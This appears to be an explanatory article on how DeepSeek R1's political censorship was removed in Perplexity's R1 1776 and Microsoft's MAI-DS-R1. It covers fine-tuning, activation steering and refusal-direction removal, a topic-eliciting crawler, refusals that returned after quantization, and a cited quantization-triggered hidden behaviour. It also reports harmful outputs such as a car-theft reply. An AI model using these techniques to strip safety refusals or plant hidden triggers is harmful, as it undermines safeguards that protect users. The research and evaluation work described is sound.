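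Microsoft added 110,000 examples from Tulu 3, an open collection of post-training data from the Allen Institute for AI. The examples come from three sets, CoCoNot, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, which teach a model when to refuse, including when a user disguises a harmful request. They make up about 24% of all 460,000 examples.

Casademunt and colleagues point out that censored Chinese models refuse sensitive political questions in a similar way to harmful instructions. Training that discourages political refusals could therefore also weaken refusals of harmful instructions, and the safety examples counteract this. But Tulu 3 was made for models that don't write reasoning traces, and Microsoft doesn't explain whether it gave the examples traces. Without them, MAI-DS-R1 could have learned to refuse harmful requests after an empty trace, much as R1 did with political questions.

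Microsoft added restrictions as well as removing them. In its model card, Microsoft says it aimed to reduce restrictions aligned with the Chinese Communist Party and improve protection against harm. In one published example unrelated to politics or danger, R1 and R1 1776 both supply the lyrics of Billy Joel's "Piano Man", while MAI-DS-R1 declines because of copyright and offers a summary.

### How the recipes compare

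| | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | About 300 topics chosen by experts | Filtered keywords |
| Prompts | Real user prompts in several languages | Generated questions, translated into several languages |
| Examples on censored topics | About 40,000 | About 350,000 |
| Source of answers and traces | Undisclosed | R1 and internal Microsoft models |
| Added safety examples | None mentioned | About 110,000 from Tulu 3 |

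Real prompts show how people ask about a subject, including when it comes up inside a request about something else. But only a company with many users can collect them, and they will be scarce for obscure topics and less common languages. Generated questions can cover every topic and language evenly, but they tend to resemble one another, and a translated question may differ from what a native speaker would ask. Language matters for R1 because its censorship is strongest in Chinese, and Chinese users outside China may be a small part of an American company's traffic.

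Neither company reported changing one of these choices while keeping the rest the same, so it isn't clear which ones mattered. Microsoft used almost nine times as many examples on censored topics as Perplexity, yet in Microsoft's own test both models answered about 99% of previously blocked prompts.

The source of the training answers may matter more than their number, because fine-tuning teaches a model what to answer as well as whether to answer. If another language model wrote Perplexity's training answers, R1 1776 has learned some of that model's political views and factual errors. Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" in the R1 1776 model card on Hugging Face. Outsiders can compare the model's account of what happened in Beijing in June 1989 with the historical record. On a question such as whether Taiwan is a country, however, a model can be frank and still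 favour one side, and the training answers largely determine which.

Casademunt and colleagues trained a Qwen model to be honest, an approach that avoids some of this. The training examples had nothing to do with China, so nobody had to write the political answers, and the developer had less influence over their content. However, the model was much smaller than R1.

### What the companies withheld, and what happened to the models

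Neither company released its training examples for censored topics. Perplexity kept its topic list and classifier private, and its model card doesn't describe the training data. Microsoft didn't publish its keywords or name the internal models that wrote answers. Of the two datasets, outsiders can inspect only the material Microsoft took from Tulu 3. They can test the finished models, but they can't repeat the training or check how closely the companies' test questions resembled their training questions.

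Both models have since largely disappeared from hosted services. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, has had no host for MAI-DS-R1 since 12 December 2025, according to its *Microsoft AI* page for the model. Microsoft retired MAI-DS-R1 from its own Foundry catalogue on 27 February 2026 and suggested any DeepSeek model in the catalogue as a replacement. A customer who followed this advice could get a model with the kind of restriction that MAI-DS-R1 was meant to remove. Microsoft later scheduled R1 itself for retirement on 13 August 2026.

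The retirement of MAI-DS-R1 affects only the hosted copy. Its weights remained available for download under the MIT licence, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki article *MAI (Microsoft)*. Microsoft has since moved to its own reasoning model, which Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes as built from scratch, with about a trillion weights, of which 35 billion are active for each token.

The automation company UiPath still supported R1 1776, a Perplexity model, in July 2025, according to its *Release notes* (2025). The reseller BazaarLink now lists the model as retired, and OpenRouter's *Perplexity* page for it shows no price. The model's weights have stayed in use longer, as a starting point for other models. Hugging Face counts 11 further fine-tuned models, 12 quantized versions and a merge made from R1 1776.

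### Steering a model with representation vectors

Steering leaves the weights alone and adjusts the activations as the model runs. At each stage of its computation, the model represents a text as a list of thousands of numbers, which mathematicians treat as a point in space. If the points for questions the model refuses lie in a different region from those for questions it answers, the difference between the two averages gives a direction:

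$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{refused}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{answered}})$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations. Subtracting some multiple of $v$ moves a question's activations away from those of the refused questions. Suppose that each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 1) for refused questions and (1, 1) for answered ones. Then $v$ is (3, 0), and subtracting it once would move a new question from (4, 2) to (1, 2). The second number, which might represent the question's subject, stays the same. In a real model the directions overlap, so steering usually changes other things too.

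Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, applied this idea to censorship. They computed a refusal vector for eight ordinary chat models, then studied three distilled versions of R1 that DeepSeek built on Qwen2.5. They gave each model 1,455 prompts from two public collections of questions likely to offend the Chinese Communist Party, along with 500 harmless ones.

| Size of distilled model | Sensitive prompts refused | Sensitive prompts with an empty trace | Sensitive prompts with both | Harmless prompts with an empty trace |
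|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 25.0% | 59.8% | 24.8% | 3.0% |
| 7 billion weights | 32.4% | 75.3% | 31.5% | 2.4% |
| 32 billion weights | 43.6% | 74.8% | 41.6% | 1.6% |

In all three models, at least 95% of the refusals followed an empty trace, but only 41% to 56% of the empty traces led to a refusal. The other replies that followed an empty trace often repeated the Chinese government's positions. Rager and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 70-billion-parameter distilled model.

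*R1dacted*, by contrast, found almost no censorship in distilled models. The two studies used different prompts, and one of Cyberey and Evans's collections consists of questions chosen because an earlier Qwen model had refused them, so some of the refusals may come from Qwen rather than R1. How the reply starts could also matter. DeepSeek recommends making its models begin with an ordinary trace, which prevents the empty trace and probably much of the censorship. Cyberey and Evans left the models free to close the trace.

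They then looked for a second vector, for suppressed reasoning. At the start of a trace, one token leads to ordinary reasoning and another to an immediate close. The difference between their probabilities gives a score from −1, for certain reasoning, to 1, for certain suppression:

$$s = P(\text{close at once}) - P(\text{begin reasoning})$$

Cyberey and Evans used these scores to compute a thought-suppression vector for the 7-billion-weight model. A question's position along this vector closely matched its score, more closely than positions along the refusal vectors had matched refusals. They attribute this to a clearer signal, since the suppression score comes directly from the model's probabilities, while the refusal score depends on searching sampled replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Steering against the vector made ordinary reasoning more likely, and steering along it made empty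 traces more likely.

The result concerns the start of the trace. Cyberey and Evans didn't report what share of sensitive questions the steered model then answered in full, or how accurate the answers were. They gave examples, including a reply that lists reasons Tiananmen is taboo in China.

In an example on Taiwan, the model without steering skipped its reasoning and maintained that Taiwan belongs to China. With moderate steering it reasoned and acknowledged that the matter was complicated, and with strong steering it recognised Taiwan as an independent nation. The position kept changing after the model had begun to reason, which is hard to explain if steering only removes a block on what the model had learned. Whoever sets the steering strength seems to have some influence over the political content of the answer, much as whoever writes the training answers does.

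### Later work on steering

Later studies have extended the method to newer models. In *Refusal Steering* (2025), García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus of Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that sells compressed models, tested Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3-Next-80B. They found that searching for set phrases no longer worked for detecting refusals, because the model often answered with government narratives, changed the subject or left information out. They had another language model judge the replies and counted these answers as refusals too.

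On 340 sensitive questions about Chinese politics, steering reduced the refusal rate from 92.35% to 23.82%. The model refused 99 of 100 harmful requests from a separate test both before and after steering. García-Ferrero and colleagues considered a refusal rate of 30% to 40% reasonable for the political set, since some of its prompts call for insurrection or for acts that carry severe legal penalties. The 23.82% rate is slightly too low by that standard, although they describe the political refusals as fully removed.

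The headline result is the best of eight versions tested on this model. With the other seven, the model refused 27% to 67% of the political prompts and 81% to 92% of the harmful requests. Some of the data used to compute the vector came from the same public collection as the 340 test questions, though the prompts were different, so results could be weaker on independently written questions.

Steering also lowered the 80-billion-weight model's score on a set of engineering questions from 76.9% to 67.7%, though its scores in mathematics and following instructions hardly changed. In two models with 4 billion weights, political refusals fell to about a third, but refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 98% to 78% in one and from 99% to 55% in the other. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that small models represent all refusals in much the same way, while a large one represents political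 and safety refusals separately. The 80-billion-weight model also differs from the small ones in design, so the comparison can't show whether size explains the difference.

The method can also add refusals. Steering the 80-billion-weight model towards refusal raised its refusal rate on questions about politics around the world from 25% to nearly 50%, with little effect on ordinary requests. Stronger steering raised the rate to 72%, but an attempt to reach 100% made the model refuse almost everything. A company that hosts an open-weight model could therefore add political restrictions as well as remove them, and users who see only the replies would have trouble telling that it had done so.

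The judge checked whether the model refused, not whether its answers were true. García-Ferrero and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that steering can't supply facts the model never learned. They argue that the method introduces no bias because the answers draw on the model's original training. But that training also taught the model to favour the government's account. A steered model could discuss a subject at length and still repeat official claims that the judge failed to recognise.

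*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) looked for this kind of slant directly. A crosscoder is a small network that describes the activations of two models with a shared set of features, so researchers can use it to find features that only one model has, without starting from a list of refused questions. In a DeepSeek-R1 model and in Qwen3, the researchers found a feature linked to agreement with the Chinese government. They strengthened or weakened it while the models answered 30 neutral questions, on subjects such as Hong Kong's democracy and media freedom in China, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the replies for alignment with official positions and for censorship. Two groups using different methods have now found internal patterns related to censorship in models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. However, thirty questions is a small sample, and the ratings depend on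 what Claude treats as a government position.

Steering works only while someone applies it, so a person who downloads the original weights gets the original behaviour. A developer who wants to distribute the change can remove the refusal direction from the weights. Casademunt and colleagues included models in their tests that had been altered this way and then lightly fine-tuned to repair any damage. They also steered models towards honesty instead of away from refusal, an approach better suited to models that state falsehoods. Multiverse Computing has released an altered version of the 80-billion-weight Qwen3-Next as Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored, and says it removed the model's political refusals.

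### Removing weights by compression

Multiverse Computing had already announced DeepSeek R1 Slim, a smaller R1 without political censorship, in *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025), published on 19 November. The model has more than 300 billion fewer weights than R1's 671 billion and needs about half the memory.

The company uses tensor networks, a mathematical tool from quantum physics that replaces a large table of numbers with a product of smaller ones. In the simplest case, a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries. If the product of a 4,000 by 1,000 table and a 1,000 by 4,000 table comes close enough to the original, the model can store those two tables instead, which have 8 million entries in total. The approximation keeps the strongest patterns in the table and loses the weaker ones.

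Multiverse Computing says the method can also isolate weights tied to a particular behaviour. The company reports that it located and removed the weights that store R1's political restrictions, then retrained the model to restore its accuracy, a step it calls healing. It says it left R1's safety behaviour unchanged.

Multiverse Computing gives little evidence for its results. It names six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and reports minimal loss of accuracy on them, but gives no scores. For censorship, it gives sample answers and mentions extensive tests, but doesn't give the number of questions or the share that the model answered. In its announcement, the company offers the model through its own service and Amazon's marketplace for cloud software, and mentions no download, so outsiders can question the model but can't examine how its weights were changed.

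Even good test results wouldn't show that the cuts removed the censorship, because the healing stage also trained the model further. That training may partly undo censorship by itself, especially if the healing data included frank political answers. To separate the two effects, the company would have to compare its model with a second copy of R1, compressed and healed without targeting the political weights, but it has reported no such comparison.

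Lin's account also gives reason to doubt that a developer could cut the restriction out by removing a few weights, since on that account the restriction shares its weights with the model's knowledge. García-Ferrero and colleagues found that the ten largest numbers in their refusal vector made up only 1.9% of its total size, which suggests that refusal depends on many parts of the activations at once. They also take this as evidence against a single refusal direction, but that doesn't follow, because one direction can have many non-zero numbers. The finding concerns activations rather than weights, so it doesn't rule out Multiverse Computing's account, but cutting a few weights would be unlikely to remove something so widely spread without affecting much else.

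## How to test whether a restriction is gone

A retrained model can fail on a sensitive question in several ways, and a test that catches one kind of failure may miss the others. If someone asks who Liu Xiaobo was, the model might refuse, make remarks about the rule of law in China that have little to do with him, or give a direct but false answer. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* reports that one Chinese model described Liu, a Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Even a model that answers correctly may still refuse questions on subjects the test didn't cover.

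A thorough evaluation measures whether the model responds, whether its answers are relevant and true, and whether unknown restrictions remain. Perplexity and Microsoft mostly measured how often their models respond.

### How often the models respond

Perplexity assembled more than 1,000 test examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely a model was to evade each question or give an overly sanitised answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, R1 censored about 85% of the questions, DeepSeek-V3 73%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 5% and o3-mini 1%. GPT-4o and R1 1776 censored none.

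A result of zero doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If a model censors a share $p$ of such questions, the chance of seeing no case among $n$ questions is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Based on a test of 1,000 questions, R1 1776 could still censor up to 0.3% of similar questions, far below R1's 85%. This limit applies only to questions like Perplexity's and to the version of the model that Perplexity tested.

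Microsoft's test used 3,300 prompts in 11 languages. Hassan and colleagues report that MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3% of them and R1 1776 answered 99.1%. That is about 23 failures against 30, a gap of roughly seven prompts. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.993 \times 0.007}{3300} + \frac{0.991 \times 0.009}{3300}} \approx 0.0022$$

or 0.22 percentage points. The gap of 0.2 points is smaller than that, so chance could easily explain it.

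Microsoft also states that MAI-DS-R1 outperformed R1 by 2.2 times, which implies that R1 answered about 45% of the prompts. This is odd, because Microsoft defines its measure as the share of "previously blocked" prompts that the updated model can answer. If R1 had blocked all 3,300, its score should be near zero. Perhaps R1 had blocked the topics but not every prompt, or answered some prompts on a second attempt. Or Microsoft may have counted some stock answers as responses, in which case the 99% figures could include them too.

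*R1dacted* tested R1 1776 through Perplexity's API on 10,030 English prompts, all of which R1 had censored. It reports no refusals or stock answers, with or without a reasoning trace. By the same calculation as before, the true rate of such responses on these kinds of prompts is probably below 0.03%. This is the best evidence that the retraining worked in English, since Perplexity chose neither the questions nor the judge.

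The table shows the share of prompts that each model censored or failed to answer.

| Test | Prompts | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Over 1,000, several languages | About 85% | 0% | Not tested |
| Microsoft | 3,300, 11 languages | About 55%, inferred | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| *R1dacted* | 10,030, English | 100%, by selection | 0% | Not tested |

The same model can get very different scores in different tests. Perplexity also released a smaller, 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776, distilled into a Llama model. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, reports a "China Censorship" score of 0.2 for this version and 80.53 for DeepSeek's own 70B distilled model. *R1dacted* found that the same DeepSeek model censored only 0.15% of the prompts in its own test. DeepSeek-V3 censored 73% of the questions in Perplexity's test and 13% in *R1dacted*'s.

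The difference probably comes partly from the languages and partly from the judges, since Perplexity's judge also counted evasive and sanitised answers. It may also depend on whether the test made the models begin an ordinary reasoning trace. A low score for a derived model therefore means little unless the starting model scores high under the same conditions.

### Whether the answers are relevant

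Microsoft had an internal language model score each answer for "satisfaction" from 0 to 4, using guidelines on relevance. MAI-DS-R1's score was 2.1 times R1's and 1.3 times R1 1776's. Since the maximum is 4, R1 1776 averaged at most about 3.1 and R1 at most about 1.9.

Hassan and colleagues think R1 1776 scored lower because it gives "templated" answers, which are factual but sometimes less relevant. Their example, the question about population control, hardly supports this. R1 1776 listed six advantages and seven drawbacks, and cited China's one-child policy as a historical abuse. MAI-DS-R1 listed five of each in nearly the same format, and both answers address the question.

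The choice of judge is also a weakness. Microsoft's internal models wrote some of the answers in MAI-DS-R1's training data, and a judge from the same family could favour answers that resemble its own. Human raters who didn't know which model had written each answer would give stronger evidence.

The testing site SpeechMap sorts responses into categories instead of giving a score. According to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), SpeechMap put 50 sensitive questions about China to several Chinese models in English, Chinese and, as a control, Finnish. A language model then sorted the responses into complete answers, evasive answers and flat denials. This separates evasion from refusal, but a complete answer can still follow the Chinese government's position.

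China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Bespoke-Stratos-32B, which the California company Bespoke Labs trained using R1, answered accurately on a variety of topics. But when asked about Taiwan, the model recommended an open mind and respect for other views, then insisted that Taiwan is an integral part of Chinese territory. A judge who checks only for refusals and off-topic answers would pass this response.

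### Whether the answers are true

*R1dacted* also compared the accuracy of R1 1776 with that of the original R1, after making the original begin an ordinary reasoning trace. It used 600 prompts, 200 each from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, chose the more accurate answer to each prompt. In another comparison, GPT-4.1 chose the answer closer to one from o3-mini-high.

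| Comparison | Preferred R1 | Preferred R1 1776 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, judged by GPT-4.1 | 58.17% | 41.83% |
| Accuracy, judged by o3 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Agreement with o3-mini-high, judged by GPT-4.1 | 69.83% | 30.17% |

The first two comparisons, which *R1dacted* labels "factual accuracy", measure which of two answers a judge preferred. One answer has to win even when both are good, so the results don't mean that only about 40% of R1 1776's answers were accurate. The preference for R1 is too large to be chance, though. A judge choosing at random would pick R1 about 300 times out of 600, give or take 12, while GPT-4.1 picked it 349 times and o3 375 times.

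For example, R1 1776 called the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 marked both statements as false. Qin had been an activist since the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s, and he signed Charter 08 but didn't write it. The answer would probably have passed Perplexity's test, because it is neither evasive nor sanitised. R1 1776 may have learned from its training answers what a dissident's biography usually contains, and used those details to fill gaps in its knowledge.

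*R1dacted* suggests that the retraining may have made the model less factual. That is plausible, but the language models used as judges may have had gaps in their own knowledge, and Perplexity's service settings could have affected the answers.

The agreement figures are harder to interpret. *R1dacted* treats o3-mini-high as relatively unbiased on China and takes R1 1776's lower agreement as a possible sign of bias. But an answer can also differ from o3-mini-high's because it is longer, contains a factual mistake or adds information that o3-mini-high left out.

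Pan and Xu avoided this problem by deciding in advance which facts an answer had to contain. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to identify her as a journalist who was arrested. If an answer lacked the key facts, they counted it as completely inaccurate. They asked every model each question in 100 separate conversations.

In Pan and Xu's study, the model that refused most often was not the one that most often gave completely inaccurate responses. When prompted in Chinese, the Chinese model BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, but only about 8% of its responses were completely inaccurate. DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of the time, and about 22% of its responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for models from outside China.

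Their standard is lenient because an answer that contains the key facts can pass even if it also makes several false claims. R1 1776's answer about Qin might pass because it correctly identifies him as a dissident whom the government imprisoned. A stricter test would break each answer into separate claims and check them all, much as Casademunt and colleagues did.

### Searching for unknown restrictions

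All these tests start from a list of questions or topics, so they can find only restrictions that someone expected. Ola, an Indian technology company, seems to have released an adapted R1 with a restriction that a test about China alone would have missed. According to China Media Project's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025), the model answered questions about China that R1 refuses, but when asked for anything critical of Narendra Modi's government, it responded that the topic was beyond its abilities.

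Rager and colleagues built a crawler that gets the list of topics from the model itself. It begins with the phrase "a sensitive topic" and repeats three steps:

1. **Generate topics.** The researchers write the opening of the model's reasoning trace, for example a statement that it remembers the full list of forbidden topics. The model continues the list, and the crawler keeps the first ten entries.
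2. **Remove duplicates.** A program translates Chinese entries into English and compares the meaning of each new entry with those already found. The researchers set the cut-off for a duplicate using 154 pairs that they had labelled by hand.
3. **Test for refusal.** The model writes six requests about the topic, and the crawler sends them back to it as prompts. If the model refuses to write or answer at least three, the crawler records the topic as refused.

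Each refused topic becomes the starting point for another round. At the end, a language model sorts the topics into groups.

The rule of three refusals in six makes the crawler better at finding consistent restrictions than occasional ones. If the model refuses a share $r$ of requests on a topic, and the six results are independent, the chance of detecting the topic is

$$P(\text{detected}) = \sum_{k=3}^{6} \binom{6}{k} r^k (1-r)^{6-k}$$

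This is 98% for a topic the model refuses 80% of the time, 66% for one it refuses half the time, and 10% for one it refuses 20% of the time.

Rager and colleagues checked their method on the 8-billion-weight version of Tulu 3, whose restrictions were already known because its developers had published safety training data covering 36 topics. They report in their abstract that the crawler found 31 of these topics within 1,000 prompts, but the recall of 0.83 they give later and their results by category both correspond to 30.

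Asking Tulu 3 directly what it refuses found 28 of the topics and took fewer prompts than the crawler. Both methods found all 16 topics in the categories of harmful language, malicious uses, misinformation, privacy, safety and social impact. Most of the topics they missed asked the model to behave like a person, such as by sharing a dream. The crawler was more useful on DeepSeek's 70B distilled model, where it found restrictions on discussing China that direct questions had not revealed.

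The crawler looks for refusals, so it can miss a restriction that appears only as stock answers. This is a serious limitation for the full R1, which mostly gives stock answers when it censors. Rager and colleagues add on their project page that a model may consistently refuse a topic but be unable to name it as forbidden. The method also requires control over the start of the model's reply. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has that control, but the APIs for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok don't allow it.

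### Refusals that returned after quantization

The crawler's most important result was that the 70B version of R1 1776 refused ten groups of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party when run with 8-bit weights, but none of them with 16-bit weights. The topics included Taiwan, human rights, censorship and historical events. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit version left its reasoning trace empty and apologised, while the 16-bit version reasoned and described the protests.

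Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship in Perplexity's own API. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service was running a quantized version, but the company had evaluated the unquantized one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Until then, some customers were using a model with restrictions that the company had found to be gone in its own test.

The crawl doesn't show that the full 671-billion-parameter R1 1776 behaves the same way. Rager and colleagues also don't specify which model size Perplexity's service was running. *R1dacted* used the same service and found no censorship in responses to 10,030 prompts, possibly because it tested the service after the fix.

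An online discussion, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, offers possible explanations, including that retraining changed the weights by less than the rounding step, so rounding erased the change. For example, if the step is 0.01 and retraining changed a weight from 0.502 to 0.504, both values round to 0.50.

But other weights are close to a boundary between two rounded values. A change from 0.504 to 0.506 becomes a change from 0.50 to 0.51, which is five times as large. If the weights are spread evenly, a change of 0.002 crosses a boundary one time in five and then becomes 0.01, so the average change is still 0.002. Rounding therefore adds noise to the retraining but doesn't simply undo it.

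Another point in the discussion is that DeepSeek trained R1 with 8-bit precision. The original weights may then already lie on rounded values, and rounding could undo a small change to any of them. This might apply to the full R1, but the 70B model's weights come from Llama.

For the 70B model, the more likely explanation is that the retraining had a fragile effect, which the noise broke. The empty trace fits this, because a small change in the probability of the first token can decide whether the model reasons at all. Nobody in the discussion had measured how much the retraining changed the weights, so this remains a guess.

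Someone could also exploit the effect deliberately. In a 2023 paper mentioned in the discussion, researchers built a model with a hidden behaviour that appears only after 8-bit quantization.

A developer therefore needs to test every version that users will run. That is difficult with open weights, because other people can make their own versions. Hugging Face lists 18 quantized versions of the 70B R1 1776. Microsoft itself released quantized weights for MAI-DS-R1, but its announcement gives only one set of test results.

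### Tests in Chinese

In two tests from March 2025, R1 1776 still gave censored answers in Chinese. China Media Project tried the free version on Perplexity's service and found its answers more nuanced in English but little changed in Chinese. The Chinese answers included the claim that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and praise for the government's record in Xinjiang.

*AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*, a TechCrunch article republished by BusinessGhana, describes the other test. A developer who uses the name xlr8harder gave several models 50 requests for text critical of the Chinese government, and R1 1776 refused many of the Chinese-language versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had translated the requests, and xlr8harder couldn't check the translations.

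Both tests took place before Perplexity's April fix, so they may have used a quantized model. Quantization can't easily explain why China Media Project got better answers in English, since the 8-bit 70B model refused in both languages. Xlr8harder suggests the retraining didn't carry over fully to Chinese because so much Chinese text on politics is already censored. Quantization could have made this worse by weakening the retraining where it was already weakest.

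Microsoft's later result of 99.1% for R1 1776 is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the restriction is gone in Chinese, because the announcement doesn't break the result down by language. If Chinese was one of the 11 languages and had an equal share of the prompts, 300 prompts were in Chinese. All 30 of R1 1776's failures could have been among them, which would make the failure rate in Chinese 10%.

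### The claim that a model is unbiased

Perplexity's promise of unbiased information goes beyond its test results. To get from the results to the word "unbiased", one needs an argument like this:

1. The test covers the subjects on which R1 was biased.
2. The judges can recognise a biased answer.
3. R1 1776 passed on almost every question.
4. A model that doesn't evade or sanitise its answers on these subjects is unbiased.
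5. Therefore, R1 1776 is unbiased.

There is good evidence that R1 1776 passed, at least for the unquantized model in English. The other premises are weaker.

People chose the topics on Perplexity's list. They are sensible choices for finding Chinese censorship, but testing them can't show how the model answers questions about abortion, gun control or Indian politics, or whether the retraining changed those answers.

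The judges may themselves be biased. If a language model wrote the training answers and a similar model judged the results, the judge could miss biases that the two models share. Human annotators can share biases too, and Perplexity hasn't said who its annotators were.

The fourth premise fails if R1 1776 picked up a slant from its training answers, and several thousand examples can shift a model's position. Osmonbekov describes an experiment in which researchers trained Llama 2 on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The trained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. Perplexity trained R1 1776 on about six times as many examples, and its test would not have detected a new slant because it measured evasion.

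A related objection is that the mostly American models used as the standard for local censorship have restrictions of their own. Meta's Oversight Board, which independently reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten models with requests for political criticism. Osmonbekov reports that, on average, they refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of those about freer countries.

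Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests. If R1 refused to write a flyer about Xi, the refusal would count as global censorship in a comparison with Claude but as local censorship in a comparison with Grok.

Adding models from more countries would help, but it wouldn't produce a neutral standard. Noels et al. (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, tested 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia in the six official languages of the United Nations. They found censorship in every group, mostly tailored to the provider's home audience.

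Despite these objections, some disputes have factual answers. Liu Xiaobo was not a Japanese scientist, and Qin Yongmin did not lead students in 1989, whichever country's models serve as the standard. Researchers can check dates, arrests, authorship and the wording of laws against records. A developer could report accuracy on such questions separately and make a well-supported claim about it.

Two accurate answers about Xinjiang can still leave different impressions, depending on what each includes and puts first. Whether Taiwan should become formally independent depends on values as well as facts. The published tests support the claim that the unquantized R1 1776 rarely refuses or evades English questions that R1 censored, but they don't show that it is unbiased.

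### Measuring political slant

Researchers have tried to measure slant directly, which is harder than it sounds. A model that agrees with whatever the user says will look pro-Chinese when the statement favours China. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, dealt with this by giving each model every statement in two versions, with the sides swapped. As a simple illustration, let $a$ be the model's response to the version that favours China and $b$ its response to the version that favours the United States, with 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement:

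$$\text{stance} = \frac{a - b}{2}$$

A model that agrees with both scores 0. One that agrees only with the version favouring China scores 1.

The study collected 19,712 responses in English and Mandarin. The developer's country, the language and the topic affected the results about equally. All 11 models, including the American ones, leaned further towards China in Mandarin. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* found a measurable difference between languages in 15 of 17 models on questions about Taiwan.

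Four of the five researchers behind the 11-model study work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, while Ju-Chun Ko, who wrote the Taiwan study, is a member of Taiwan's parliament. Researchers in such different positions both found an effect of language, so their politics probably don't explain the result. They might still disagree about which language gives the better answer. Ko writes that several Western models perform "worse" in Chinese, a judgement that depends on a view of Taiwan's status.

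Asking a model to describe its own politics doesn't help much. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that models rate themselves as centrist, while their answers to individual political statements place them on the libertarian left. The centre of such a questionnaire depends on which statements the designers chose, so it may not be neutral.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define neutrality by how people on opposing sides rate an answer. Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the two sides' approval of an answer $y$, from 0 to 1. They first discard any answer that another one beats with one side without losing approval from the other. From the remaining set $\mathcal{P}$, they choose the answer with the smallest gap:

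$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

Suppose answer A gets approval of 0.80 from one side and 0.40 from the other, B gets 0.65 and 0.60, and C gets 0.50 from both. C has no approval gap between the sides, but the rule eliminates it because both sides prefer B. B then wins because its gap is 0.05, compared with 0.40 for A. The rule keeps a developer from achieving neutrality with an answer that both sides dislike equally, such as a refusal.

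The researchers tested this with 7,434 participants in the United States and 20 divisive issues. They chose questions of policy, such as whether to tax carbon, over questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. The default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick won more approval on average from the liberal side, while those of Grok 4.1 did not. When GPT-5.4 had to write one short paragraph for each side, the average gap in approval between the two sides fell below 5%. Participants approved of these balanced answers almost as much as of answers that took their own side, with an average loss of less than 10%.

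The results make it risky to treat American models' default answers as neutral, even on American politics. They also suggest that a developer can get closer to neutrality by asking the model for both sides' arguments, at least on the issues in the study. But people's approval can't replace a check for accuracy, because they may approve of a false statement that suits their side.

Neither Perplexity nor Microsoft reported a test of this kind. To run one on Taiwan's status, a company would have to decide whose approval counts. An answer that satisfies both supporters and opponents of independence in Taiwan might be unpopular in mainland China, and American participants might prefer a third.

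## What else a derived model loses or inherits

Retraining R1 on political questions changes weights that the model also uses to do mathematics, write code and refuse dangerous requests, so it can damage abilities or safeguards that nobody meant to change. It can also leave some of the starting model's traits in place, and any model that writes the training answers may pass on its own traits.

### Harmful answers

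Microsoft tested R1, R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 on 320 queries from HarmBench, a public collection of requests that a safe model should decline. It used a publicly available classifier to check the answers and the reasoning traces separately for harmful content. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the model's page in the Azure catalogue, gives the share of queries that produced harmful text but not the number of queries in each group. The percentages are consistent with 159 standard requests, 81 with background text and 80 for copyrighted material.

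| Harmful output | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Answers to standard requests | 25.8% | 28.9% | 12.6% |
| Answers to requests with background text | 49.4% | 55.6% | 32.1% |
| Answers to requests for copyrighted material | 75.0% | 78.7% | 26.3% |
| All reasoning traces | 39.4% | 32.5% | 13.4% |

R1 gave 141 harmful answers and MAI-DS-R1 gave 67, so Microsoft is right that its retraining cut them by more than half. But copyright queries account for 39 of that reduction of 74. On the other 240 queries, harmful answers fell 43%, from 81 to 46.

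The retraining therefore made MAI-DS-R1 stricter about copyright in general, and its refusal to write out the lyrics of "Piano Man" was one example. But the model sometimes withholds little when it refuses. Hassan and colleagues print its reply to a request to name three easily stolen cars and ways to steal them. MAI-DS-R1 first declines to help with theft, then describes many of the same weaknesses R1 did, in the same makes of car.

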